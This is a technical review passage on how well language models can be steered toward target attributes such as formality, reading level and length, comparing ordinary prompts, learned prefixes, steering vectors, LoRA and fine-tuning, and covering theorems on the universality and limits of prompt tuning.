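Cheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B). When the prompt contained no examples, none of them was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. Training may be part of the reason. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), training for helpfulness and harmlessness pulls models towards a generic, educated assistant, and this default often overrides the persona a user requests.

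With five example sentences, one each for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still was not. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3.

The dialogues suggest that Qwen copies the nearest example and changes a few words. When asked for a formality score of 76.19 per cent, it wrote about a woman who checked her ticket and boarded a train. That text scored 64.04. In its second attempt, she presented her ticket and took a seat, and the score rose to 76.31. Few readers would notice a difference in formality between the two, so part of what the model controls may be quirks in the scoring rather than formality itself.

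Feedback often led to overshooting, even though the message stated both the target and the last score. In one dialogue with a target of 96.31 per cent, Qwen's first answer scored 99.72. Four corrections lowered the score only to 99.64, and the last answer was identical to the second. That miss is within the tolerance, but the plotted trajectories for many other requests also overshoot strongly instead of settling on the target.

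A model can also be fully controllable without following the number in the request. Coverage is the share of the range in the controllable set, and full coverage requires only that some request produces an output in each bin. A heater with the wrong numbers on its dial could still reach every temperature. Two image models covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Qwen3-4B did much better on formality with five examples, with a typical error of 0.09.

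When Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples, each larger model covered more of the formality range. (The main text gives five turns for these dialogues, but the figure caption gives one.) Accuracy improved most between the two smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for outputs drawn at random. A model that always wrote at 0.5 would also miss by 0.25. The larger models do respond to the requested number, since their results correlate with it, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B has a far lower average error when given five examples.

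### Integers, string lengths and word lengths

A neural network assigns the formality scores, so Cheng and colleagues also tested attributes that a program can check. With five examples in the prompt, only Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked to write an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B usually wrote the requested kind of number, but not from enough openings to count as fully controllable. The algorithm drops a target after one failure, so such a result is to be expected and doesn't mean that the model cannot write even numbers.

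For strings of 1 to 10 characters, Gemma3-4B had the best coverage, at 80 per cent. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma covered 61 per cent of the range, SmolLM3 18 per cent and Qwen 7 per cent. Qwen often gave stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The ranking of models changes from task to task, and Qwen, which did worst on word length, did best on even and odd numbers.

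The word-length figures need some caution. One of the five examples in the prompt gives "Stop redistribution!" as a sentence averaging 10 letters per word, but the average is 9. The settings also fit this task poorly. A tolerance of 0.1 divides the range from 2 to 10 into 80 bins, so a model that followed every request exactly would put about 1.25 per cent of its answers in each. That is below the threshold *p* = 0.05, so none of the bins would count as reachable and the theorem would guarantee nothing about them. But the gap between 61 and 7 per cent is too large for the settings to explain, because they were the same for both models.

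### Some string and a sensible instruction

These experiments used different targets and different sets of prompts from the searches in which optimized prefixes almost always produced a likely next token, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Let $f(x,u)$ be the measured attribute of the model's answer to prompt *u* in context *x*, and let *y* be the target.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
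| Some string works | $\lvert f(x,u)-y\rvert \le \gamma$ for at least one string *u* |
| Ordinary prompts reach the target | A prompt drawn from a chosen distribution comes within $\gamma$ of *y* with probability at least *p* |
| The instruction for *y* works | $\lvert f(x,u_y)-y\rvert \le \gamma$, where $u_y$ is the prompt that asks for *y* |

GenCtrl defines a reachable set by the first condition, applied to whatever prompts the operator allows, but its algorithm estimates the second. Sampling from a template in which only a number varies will never produce an optimized string. Sampling from all strings would not help much. If one ten-token prompt in $10^{48}$ works, the first theorem requires about $5 \times 10^{48}$ samples, whereas a search guided by gradients may find the prompt after testing tens of thousands.

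The low coverage without examples is therefore no evidence that the missing formality values are unreachable. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input produces the requested values, including the extremes of 0 and 1. They also state that their guarantees do not apply to other distributions of prompts, starting contexts or measures. Adding five examples is such a change, and it made two partly controllable models fully controllable.

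What a sensible instruction usually produces also differs from what it can produce. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap for requests to rewrite a text. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length, so each text is a point in four dimensions. The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the result. The paper splits this error into miscalibration, which means moving too much or too little in the requested direction, and side effects.

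Suppose the meeting note scores 0.3 for both formality and reading difficulty, and the user asks for a formality of 0.7 with no other change. The model returns a note that scores 0.5 for formality and 0.6 for difficulty. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}$, or 0.36. Miscalibration is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the model made only half of the requested change. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.36, or 0.83, because most of the movement was in a direction the user didn't ask for.

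In Chang and colleagues' main test of 2,048 requests, the median steering error of Llama3.3-70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random targets. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Llama3.3-70B also had a median side-effect score of 0.718. Its steering error was higher for requests that went against common correlations. When the user wanted a text both harder to read and more formal, or both easier and less formal, the error was 0.404, but it rose to 0.535 when the two had to move in opposite directions. Vague wording explains only part of these results. The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers, but the researchers grouped targets and results into the ranges these words implied before comparing them.

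Better instructions reduced miscalibration in Llama3.1-8B from 0.667 to 0.444 but left severe side effects. Chang and colleagues then gave this model the same prompt several times and kept the best answer by their own measure. With four attempts, its median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. So the model could answer an ordinary prompt well, but it rarely did. Fixing this by sampling more takes a lot of compute, because each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

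### Later tests on larger models

Studies from 2026 also find that models respond to prompts, but with poor accuracy. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked models with 11 to 14 billion parameters for text at five levels of a trait. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and a rank correlation of 1 meant that its ranking matched the intended order. Gemma 3-12B reached 1.00 for formality in stories, and 0.96 when the prompt also set a level of assertiveness. Other combinations were much less stable. The correlation for humour in Llama's stories fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, although Qwen3-14B's barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.90. In Llama's arguments, the requested level of clarity had no visible effect even when the prompt set no other trait.

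The errors that GenCtrl found can occur even when the rank correlation is perfect. If five requests, ordered from informal to formal, produced formality scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, the order would be perfect, but the user would still have no way to get an informal note.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked hosted commercial models, mostly fast and cheap versions, for passages at one of five reading levels. Each level was a range of US school grades calculated from standard readability formulas. With a single prompt, 31.6 per cent of passages from gpt-5-mini and from gemini-3-flash fell in the requested range, as did 21.1 per cent from grok-4.1-fast, with 38 passages per model. Passages for the two easiest levels came out too easy by about two to three grades, and those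 for Level 3 came out too hard by about six. Asking for Level 3 instead of Level 2 therefore moved the text by roughly ten grades, although the centres of the two ranges are only two grades apart. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fixing this requires feedback rather than a better prompt, but they do not compare different prompts, and a corrected scale or examples might reduce errors this regular.

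Their feedback loop was far more accurate. A program measures the passage, selects whether to change words, sentence structure or both, and has the model make the edit. The program accepts an edit only if it brings the text closer to the target and keeps enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. Between 92.5 and 98.8 per cent of passages reached the requested range within five rounds, with an average of fewer than two. In GenCtrl's dialogues, by contrast, each new answer replaced the last one even when it was worse, which may be one reason feedback overshot there.

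The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the loop started from existing passages while the single prompt had to produce a passage from scratch. Zhou and colleagues also scored the loop with the same formula it optimised, so they claim control over that formula, not over how difficult people find the text. The loop's check on content would also miss some errors, such as a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent". But every step in the loop was an ordinary instruction, and nobody directly edited the model's weights or activations, so much of the inaccuracy of single prompts comes from how people use them rather than from a limit on what prompts can reach.

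## What learned prefixes cannot do that fine-tuning can

An operator who has a few hundred formal notes and wants more like them can train a soft prompt or a prefix on the notes instead of guessing which instruction will work. Ordinary prompting is restricted to a fixed vocabulary and fixed weights. Soft prompts and prefixes remove the first restriction, and fine-tuning removes both, so comparing these methods helps show which limits come from the vocabulary and which from the weights.

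### From words to free vectors

Li and Liang introduced prefix tuning for summarising news and turning tables of facts into sentences. In one test, GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, described restaurants from entries such as name, price and customer rating. The prefix had about 250,000 trainable numbers. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches human-written descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

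| What they trained | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 input embedding | 48.1 |
| 10 input embeddings | 62.2 |
| 20 input embeddings | 61.9 |
| A prefix at every layer | 69.7 |
| All the weights | 68.2 |

The scores fit Li and Liang's ranking of full prefixes above trained embeddings. Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so they treat the embedding scores as an upper bound on what hard prompts could achieve. But training may not find the best possible embeddings, so the measured scores could be below the true bound. The embeddings may score lower than prefixes because they set only the model's input, or because twenty embeddings contain only about 20,000 numbers, a twelfth as many as the prefix.

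In Li and Liang's experiments, prefixes did not always match fine-tuning. On news summaries, fine-tuning scored 37.25 on a measure of word overlap, and a prefix with 2 per cent as many parameters as the model scored 36.05. But prefixes did better with 50 to 500 training examples and on unfamiliar topics. On a table-to-text task, GPT-2 Medium scored 45.6 BLEU with a prefix on categories absent from training, and 27.7 after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller for GPT-2 Large, which scored 47.7 with a prefix and 43.1 after fine-tuning. Li and Liang suspect this is because leaving the weights unchanged preserves the model's general knowledge, but they call the reason for prefixes' advantage an open question.

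A free vector can carry far more information than a token. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, one-token prompts can produce at most *V* different texts under greedy decoding. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) construct a transformer that can produce any of the $V^N$ texts of length *N* when given the right free vector. Each coordinate of the vector stores one token of the text, and the model reads one coordinate per step. They also found that the 32,000 one-token prompts for LLaMA-7B led to 24,426 different continuations, while a partial search over one free vector found 46,812.

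Yu and colleagues prove a related limit on hard prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible assignment of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. By contrast, they cite proofs that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorise any finite dataset. They also prove that finding the best hard prompt within such a length limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An operator can train a soft prompt with gradient descent, although this too may end at a poor solution.

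These positive results require weights designed to read answers from a table in the prompt. A model trained on text has no such mechanism, so a prefix has to work through attention layers trained for other purposes.

### What a prefix does inside one attention layer

Consider one attention head and a prefix of one vector, with key $K_s$ and value $V_s$. The prefix adds one term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weight that position *i* gives to content token *j* becomes

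$$w'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Q_i\cdot K_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}})}{\exp(Q_i\cdot K_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}) + \sum_{m\le i}\exp(Q_i\cdot K_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}})} = (1-a_i)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight without the prefix and $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. As with the prompts in the Self-Attention Control Theorem, the old output $o_i$ shrinks and the prefix adds a contribution of its own:

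$$o'_i = (1-a_i)\,o_i + a_i V_s.$$

The prefix shrinks all the content weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. It always adds a multiple of $V_s$ to the output, regardless of the text. Petrov and colleagues checked both formulas on a head in LLaMA's first layer, and the measured attention and outputs matched them.

Suppose a head attends to three content tokens, "meeting", "moved" and "Thursday", with exponentiated scores of 5, 3 and 2. Their values are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A prefix vector with an exponentiated score of 10 and a value of (0, 4) receives half the attention.

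| | "meeting" | "moved" | "Thursday" | Prefix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | none | (1, 0.6) |
| With the prefix | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | (0.5, 2.3) |
| After fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | none | (0.4, 0.6) |

No prefix can make this head attend more to "Thursday" than to "meeting", because "Thursday" gets 40 per cent as much attention as "meeting" whatever the prefix. Fine-tuning can reverse the order by changing the query and key matrices, as in the last row.

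For this one text, a prefix with half the attention and a value of (−0.2, 0.6) could still produce the fine-tuned output of exactly (0.4, 0.6). But the same prefix may not work for other texts. Suppose "Friday" replaces "Thursday", and the new token has the same score but a value that differs by a vector $\delta$. In the original model, the head's output changes by 0.2$\delta$. Fine-tuning makes the head more sensitive to the day of the meeting, raising the change to 0.5$\delta$, while the prefix reduces it to 0.1$\delta$.

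With *n* prefix vectors, the added vector depends on how the model divides attention among them for a given text, and it can vary within a subspace of up to *n* dimensions. Trained prefixes may not use all of these dimensions. Petrov and colleagues trained ten prefix vectors to make GPT-2 classify emotions. In the first layer, each vector's share of the prefix attention was almost the same for every text, so the ten vectors acted like one. In the third layer, three of the shares varied widely from text to text.

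Each vector in a learned prefix may have two competing roles, since its key must attract attention while its value must supply useful information. Li and Liang use a feedforward network to generate the keys and values from a smaller set of numbers, because training them directly was unstable. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives keys and values a shared structure, which reduces the number of examples needed to learn them. Tying keys to values restricts what a prefix can express but makes a good prefix easier to find.

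### What later layers can recover

A prefix that cannot reorder attention in one layer may still do so in the next, because it changes the states that the next layer reads. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let every position give the first-layer prefix the same share *a*, and let *M* combine the second layer's query and key matrices. Leaving out constant scaling, the second-layer score of token *j* for position *i* becomes

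$$(1-a)^2\, o_i^\top M o_j \;+\; a(1-a)\, V_s^\top M o_j \;+\; \text{terms that are equal for all } j.$$

The equal terms cancel in the softmax if the second layer has no prefix of its own. The middle term can raise the scores of some tokens relative to others. Suppose the original scores were 2, 1 and 0 for "meeting", "moved" and "Thursday", and $V_s^\top M o_j$ is −4, 0 and 4. If *a* is one half, the new scores are −0.5, 0.25 and 1, so "Thursday" now has the highest score.

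However, the middle term doesn't depend on *i*, so it gives every position the same preference. The prefix can make the whole note attend to dates, but it can't introduce a rule such as "attend to tokens equal to the one at this position". That kind of rule depends on the first term, which compares the two positions through *M*. The prefix can only scale that term down, while fine-tuning can change *M*. If positions give the prefix different shares, the strength of the preference can vary between them, which allows a limited form of comparison.

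A real transformer also has feedforward networks, which can turn a constant shift into changes that depend on the text. The theory for one layer therefore doesn't establish what a prefix can do to a whole model. With suitable weights, a prefixed transformer can approximate any function in a broad class. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described soft prompting and prefix tuning as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but the wording in the later version is "potentially less expressive".

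The later wording is also safer because fine-tuning cannot always do everything a prefix can. For example, in a rotary model without a start token, a prefix can make a first-layer head distinguish "a a" from "a a a", but fine-tuning cannot. As the text grows, the prefix receives less attention and the head's output moves away from $V_s$.

### Sorting and counting

Petrov and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained from scratch. They first trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then trained it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but a trained prefix of one vector achieved 0 per cent. The attention patterns fit the theory. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, fine-tuning reversed this order, and the prefix left it unchanged.

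Prefixes worked well when the model already had the necessary skills. Another one-layer model learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two), with nothing in the input to indicate which to perform. It picked each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector could make it perform any one of the four, with accuracies between 90 and 98 per cent. In a deeper model with the same training, a prefix of 12 vectors also combined two skills, sorting in ascending order and adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy.

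With a trained prefix, the same deeper model scored only 1 per cent on double histogram, a task that replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. Each position has to find the digits equal to its own, as in the rule a prefix can't add through the middle term.

To check whether 12 vectors simply had too few parameters, Petrov and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it. At rank one, the correction is a product of two vectors, $bc^\top$, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs only 2,000 trained numbers.

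| Change to a model trained on the four tasks | Trainable parameters | Accuracy on double histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix of 12 vectors | Same number | 0% |
| Rank-one LoRA on the feedforward networks | Same number | 92% |

The number of parameters therefore does not explain the failure. The inability to change attention matrices does not fully explain it either, because this version of LoRA did not change them. It changed only the feedforward networks, which changed the inputs to later attention layers. A prefix also affects the inputs to later layers, but training did not find one that achieved the same result.

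A score of 0 also does not prove that no suitable prefix exists. In further tests with up to 32 layers and 100 prefix vectors, prefixes still failed on double histogram every time. But in the 32-layer model, a prefix of 50 vectors also failed on three of the tasks from the model's original training, while prefixes of 10 and 100 vectors succeeded. That failure probably came from how the prefix was trained, and Petrov and colleagues ran this model only once for each setting. On a related task, which keeps only the digits that occur at least a given number of times, the longest prefixes scored about 50 per cent. The researchers take this as a hint that combining existing skills may not fully explain when prefixes work.

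### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues study a case in which theory can say exactly what the model ought to predict. They trained their coin-flip models with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. After *k* heads in *n* flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is heads with probability

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The target was a mixture of two coins, one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 80 per cent. Each sequence uses one coin, chosen with equal probability. The ideal predictor quickly identifies the coin, and its predicted probability of heads then settles near 0.2 or 0.8.

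A hard prefix is a set of made-up flips. If it contains *h* heads and *t* tails, the ideal pretrained predictor's posterior over the coin's bias *p* is proportional to $p^h(1-p)^t$. This curve never has more than one peak, and a longer prefix makes it narrower. The two-coin task requires a distribution with two spikes, at 0.2 and 0.8, which no hard prefix can produce. The table gives the predicted probability of heads.

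| Flips seen after the prefix | Ideal for two coins | Pretrained, no prefix | Pretrained, prefix of 3 heads and 3 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The prefix restrains the prediction after ten heads but makes the predictor respond too slowly to eight heads and two tails. Both the original training and the prefix contribute to this problem. A predictor trained only on these two coins would predict correctly without a prefix.

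This argument covers hard prefixes and ideal predictors. A soft prefix might get around the limit because it contains inputs that the model never saw in training. Genewein and colleagues tested this. A soft prefix of six vectors made the transformer's predictions ideal on an easier target, a single coin with a bias of 0.2. On the two-coin mixture, it improved the predictions but did not make them ideal, and lengthening it to 25 vectors gave only marginal gains.

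Changing the transformer's weights, through either full fine-tuning or rank-four LoRA, produced ideal performance on the same mixture. Training used sequences of 50 flips, and performance remained ideal in tests on longer sequences. Full fine-tuning also worked in an LSTM, an older type of network without attention. Three other variants changed only the LSTM's input layer, only its output layer, or both, and two of them worked.

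As with the sorting tasks, the soft-prompt result shows what training found, and the transformer had only one attention layer. The architecture itself does not seem to rule out a good prefix. When Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, its predictions on the two-coin mixture were close to ideal for the first 50 flips, then quickly got worse.

In the experiment, soft prefixes produced off-distribution states that did not disrupt the later computation. On the single coin, these states came with better predictions than hard prefixes gave, but on the mixture, being able to produce them was not enough for successful control.

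### Which states each method opens up

Prefix tuning can produce some of the same states as steering. Suppose that the operator adds a steering vector to the residual stream just after an attention step, which has the same effect as shifting each head's output by some vector $\delta$. A prefix shifts a head's output by $a_i(V_s - o_i)$. If the value vectors are free, setting

$$V_s = o_i + \delta/a_i$$

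for each head reproduces the steered state exactly at one position of one text. A prefix can therefore also reach states that no hard prompt can. In the earlier picture of a convex hull, the operator can place a new corner anywhere.

Reproducing steering at two positions is much harder. The same $V_s$ would have to equal both $o_1+\delta/a_1$ and $o_2+\delta/a_2$, which is possible only if the two original outputs differ by a multiple of $\delta$. A prefix can approximate steering if it receives very little attention and has a very large value vector, because it then adds a noticeable shift while barely shrinking the original output. But the size of the shift depends on the prefix's share of attention. If every score is zero, a prefix vector receives a tenth of the attention when there are nine text tokens and a hundredth when there are 99. A value of $10\delta$ adds $\delta$ in the first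 case and $0.1\delta$ in the second, while steering adds $\delta$ in both.

Soft prompts have less freedom than full prefixes because normalisation limits how far they can move a state. But their embeddings vary continuously, so they may cover whole regions of the state space where hard prompts reach only isolated points. Whether training can find a soft prefix that reproduces a steered output is a separate, experimental question.

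*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) examines when steering can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token. Suppose a later position gives an existing token an exponentiated attention score of 2 and the added token a score of 6. The operator can steer the existing token so that its exponentiated score becomes 8 and its value becomes a quarter of its old value plus three quarters of the added token's value. The attention head then produces exactly the same output at the later position without the added token. To set the score and value separately, the operator needs a direction in the hidden state that changes the score but not the value.

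The match depends on which position is attending. Another position might give the two tokens scores of 6 and 2, and the steered token would then have the wrong mixture. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from a set of queries for which the match is exact. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error usually rose when they added more prompt tokens or steered more positions. Their theorems assume that the other hidden states stay fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent in a complete model. Still, a steered state can have the same effect on an attention head as an ordinary prompt, even if no prompt produces that state.

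Prefix Steering, which is different from prefix tuning, adds an existing steering vector for one or five tokens, starting at the final prompt token. In tests on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, these short interventions often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, with less damage to general accuracy. After the steering stops, it can affect the rest of the answer only through the altered states that later tokens attend to and through the text already written. A prompt can also affect the answer through these two routes, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

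### Comparing prefixes, steering and LoRA on equal terms

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains a single input embedding for each behaviour and places it after the user's prompt. A soft prompt at the front cannot attend to the text that follows, so its states are the same for every request, but one at the end can attend to the request, and its deeper states change accordingly. Petrov and colleagues say that their theoretical limits do not necessarily apply to soft prompts in this position. The limits do apply to full prefix vectors placed at the end, because training fixes those vectors at every layer.

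According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), recent work by Dherin and colleagues indicates that prompting, steering and efficient fine-tuning can all be written as low-rank changes to the weights. For steering, this takes one line of algebra. If the vector $\delta$ enters a matrix *W* together with the input *x*, then

$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{(W\delta)\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x.$$

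The correction has rank one, like the smallest LoRA update, but it contains *x*. It therefore changes with the input, although the vector it adds is always $W\delta$. LoRA uses one fixed correction, $bc^\top$, which adds $b(c\cdot x)$, a multiple of $b$ that depends on the input.

Although these methods share a low-rank form, they are not equally expressive. If $c\cdot x$ is positive for formal requests and negative for casual ones, rank-one LoRA can push the two kinds of request in opposite directions and increase the distance between them. A steering vector moves both by the same amount. A single prefix vector that receives the same share of attention in both cases pulls both towards $V_s$, which brings them closer together.

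Direct experimental comparisons are still scarce. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) finds that most studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and few include fine-tuning. *Why Steering Works* (2026) applies one training method to direct updates to some of the weights, LoRA and steering vectors. Using the same objective makes the comparison fairer, since a trained LoRA correction might otherwise beat a simple difference of means only because it had better training.

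A comparison of equally sized methods can still be unfair if they learn from different data. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering, LoRA and ReFT, which trains low-rank changes to activations, on 11 tasks, with every method limited to rank one and applied at every token. The steering methods get their vectors from labeled prompts and use example answers only to tune the strength, while LoRA and ReFT train on those answers token by token. If LoRA did better in such a test, the cause could be its training data rather than what it can express.

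## When learned prefixes can approximate any function

In the sorting and coin-flip experiments, the frozen weights came from training. If a designer can choose the frozen weights with prefixes in mind, a prefix alone can make a model compute almost any function. This result is called a universality theorem. For a given class of functions and error tolerance $\varepsilon$, every function *f* in the class has a prefix that brings the frozen model's output within $\varepsilon$ of *f*.

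### A model that contains every answer

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove universality by listing functions. They round inputs and outputs to a grid. For example, if both are single numbers and the grid has ten values, each function assigns one of ten outputs to each of ten inputs, so there are $10^{10}$ functions. They then build a transformer that contains all of these functions and use the soft prompt to select one.

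The proof covers all Lipschitz functions, which are functions whose output changes by at most *L* times the change in input. But a finer grid requires a new transformer, and with 100 grid values that transformer would have to contain $10^{200}$ functions. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) objects that such weights are not really fixed. Under his stricter standard, the same weights must work for every function and every level of accuracy, and only the prefix may change.

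### A lookup in one attention head

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) meets this standard with a single attention head. The inputs are unit vectors, or points on a sphere. The theorem assumes a sphere of at least eight dimensions, but the construction is easier to follow on a circle, where an input is an angle $\theta$. Suppose the target is $f(\theta) = \cos\theta$.

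1. The operator picks *N* evenly spaced angles $\theta_k$. Each prefix vector stores the point on the circle at one of these angles, along with the target's value there, $f(\theta_k)$.
2. The frozen query and key matrices compare the input with each stored point. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the nearest stored point gets the highest score. The operator multiplies the stored points by a number $\kappa$, which controls how strongly attention favours near points over far ones.
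3. The frozen weights also give text tokens extremely low scores for one another, so nearly all attention goes to the prefix.
4. The frozen value matrix copies the stored values to the output.

The head therefore computes a weighted average of the stored values:

$$\text{output}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\kappa\cos(\theta-\theta_k)}\, f(\theta_k)}{\sum_k e^{\kappa\cos(\theta-\theta_k)}}.$$

| Prefix vectors | $\kappa$ | Output at 0° (target 1) | Output at 60° (target 0.5) |
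|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

With four vectors and a high $\kappa$, the output jumps from one stored value to the next. With 36 vectors and a low $\kappa$, the head averages over too much of the circle and flattens the wave. Greater accuracy requires both more vectors and a higher $\kappa$.

A higher $\kappa$ makes the prefix vectors longer, and Petrov suggests this is why trained prefixes tend to be longer than token embeddings. Wang and colleagues found that a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B kept growing in size until the training loss levelled off. However, the construction leaves out normalisation, which would cancel the extra length of a soft prompt before the first attention step. Full prefix tuning avoids this because it sets the keys directly.

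The third step needs a small change when the text has several tokens. Petrov's weights multiply the dot product of two text tokens by a large negative number. If the tokens are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is also negative, so their score becomes extremely high. To fix this, we can give every text token an extra coordinate of 1 and apply the negative number only to that coordinate.

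With a head like this, a prefix could also imitate steering. In an ordinary head, the shift a prefix causes depends on the text and its length. In this head, the text gets almost no attention, so a single prefix vector with value $\delta$ adds almost exactly $\delta$ at every position, as a steering vector would.

A prefix can let an attention head compute functions that retraining the head's own weights could not make it compute. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers texts of one token. Without a prefix, all attention goes to that token, so the output is an affine function of the token's state (a matrix product plus a constant), whatever the head's weights are. Adding almost any prefix makes the output non-affine.

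### How long the prefix has to be

For a sphere of *m* dimensions, Petrov proves that a prefix length of order

$$\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$$

is enough. With *m* = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies this bound by about $10^{114}$. Petrov notes that the bound may not be tight.

A simpler argument gives a much lower estimate of the number of vectors needed. If $\kappa$ is high enough, nearly all the attention goes to stored points close to the input. The error is then about as large as the change in *f* between neighbouring stored points, so the distance between them has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Covering an *m*-dimensional sphere that densely takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-m}$ points. In eight dimensions, halving the error requires about 256 times as many vectors. Petrov gives the same rate for the number of parameters needed when one trains the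 weights instead.

Even so, a grid with ten points in each of eight directions has 100 million points. The model must compare each text token's query with every prefix vector, so the computation needed to run it grows in proportion to the length of the prefix.

Other constructions shorten the prompt or relax the conditions on the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) greatly reduces the number of prompt tokens needed by using a special activation function in the first layer of an eight-layer transformer. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the weights do not have to be designed. They use a single attention layer with random weights and solve linear equations to find prompt vectors that produce the required attention scores. The prompt can then approximate any function that meets a looser version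 of the Lipschitz condition, with a trade-off between the number of prompt vectors, their length and the layer's dimension.

### From one input to a whole text

The single head handles each token separately, but most tasks depend on the whole text. Petrov therefore uses *T* + 2 attention layers for a text of *T* tokens. The first two layers merge the text into one number by interleaving the digits of its coordinates, much as 0.25 and 0.71 could become 0.2751. Each remaining layer looks up the output for one position.

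This proof has a gap. Petrov treats the function that spreads out the digits as Lipschitz, but its values lie in the Cantor set, which contains no intervals. A function from an interval into such a set has to jump unless it is constant, and the single-head theorem covers only continuous functions. A continuous function can still closely match the digit-spreading function on all but a small share of inputs, so the argument can keep the average error small, which is the standard Wang and colleagues use. Keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ on every text would need a different argument.

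### Two examples that no prefix can learn

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit for a single transformer layer with given weights. A simplified version uses two texts, "boss:" and "friend:", that both end in the colon token. Suppose the operator wants the state at the colon to become more formal after "boss" and more casual after "friend".

In the first layer, the colon has the same query in both texts, so its relative attention to each prefix vector is the same, and so is the weighted average of those vectors. The prefix shrinks each original output and adds a positive multiple of this average. Suppose that both original outputs are 0 in a coordinate for formality, and the targets are 1 and −1. A prefix of any length then moves both outputs in the same direction along this coordinate, so at least one misses its target by at least 1. Fine-tuning the feedforward network can still separate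 the two texts if the original outputs differ in another coordinate.

Wang and colleagues tested three datasets of this kind with ten-dimensional tokens. Adding vectors to the prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length, whereas fine-tuning the feedforward network brought it almost to zero. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to approximate matches, and also to layers with several heads if the state has enough dimensions for the number of heads.

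Wang and colleagues prove a limit for deeper models, but only under strong conditions. Every attention and feedforward step must reduce the differences between its inputs, which restricts the size of the prompt. Under these conditions the model is invertible, so no prompt can make two different texts produce exactly the same output.

They also construct datasets of *n* examples that one layer needs at least *n* prompt vectors, or *nd* trained numbers, to memorise. LoRA can memorise *n* examples with on the order of *nd* parameters too, so the comparison doesn't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters, although prompts may need more than the *nd* minimum.

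### How much a soft prompt can store

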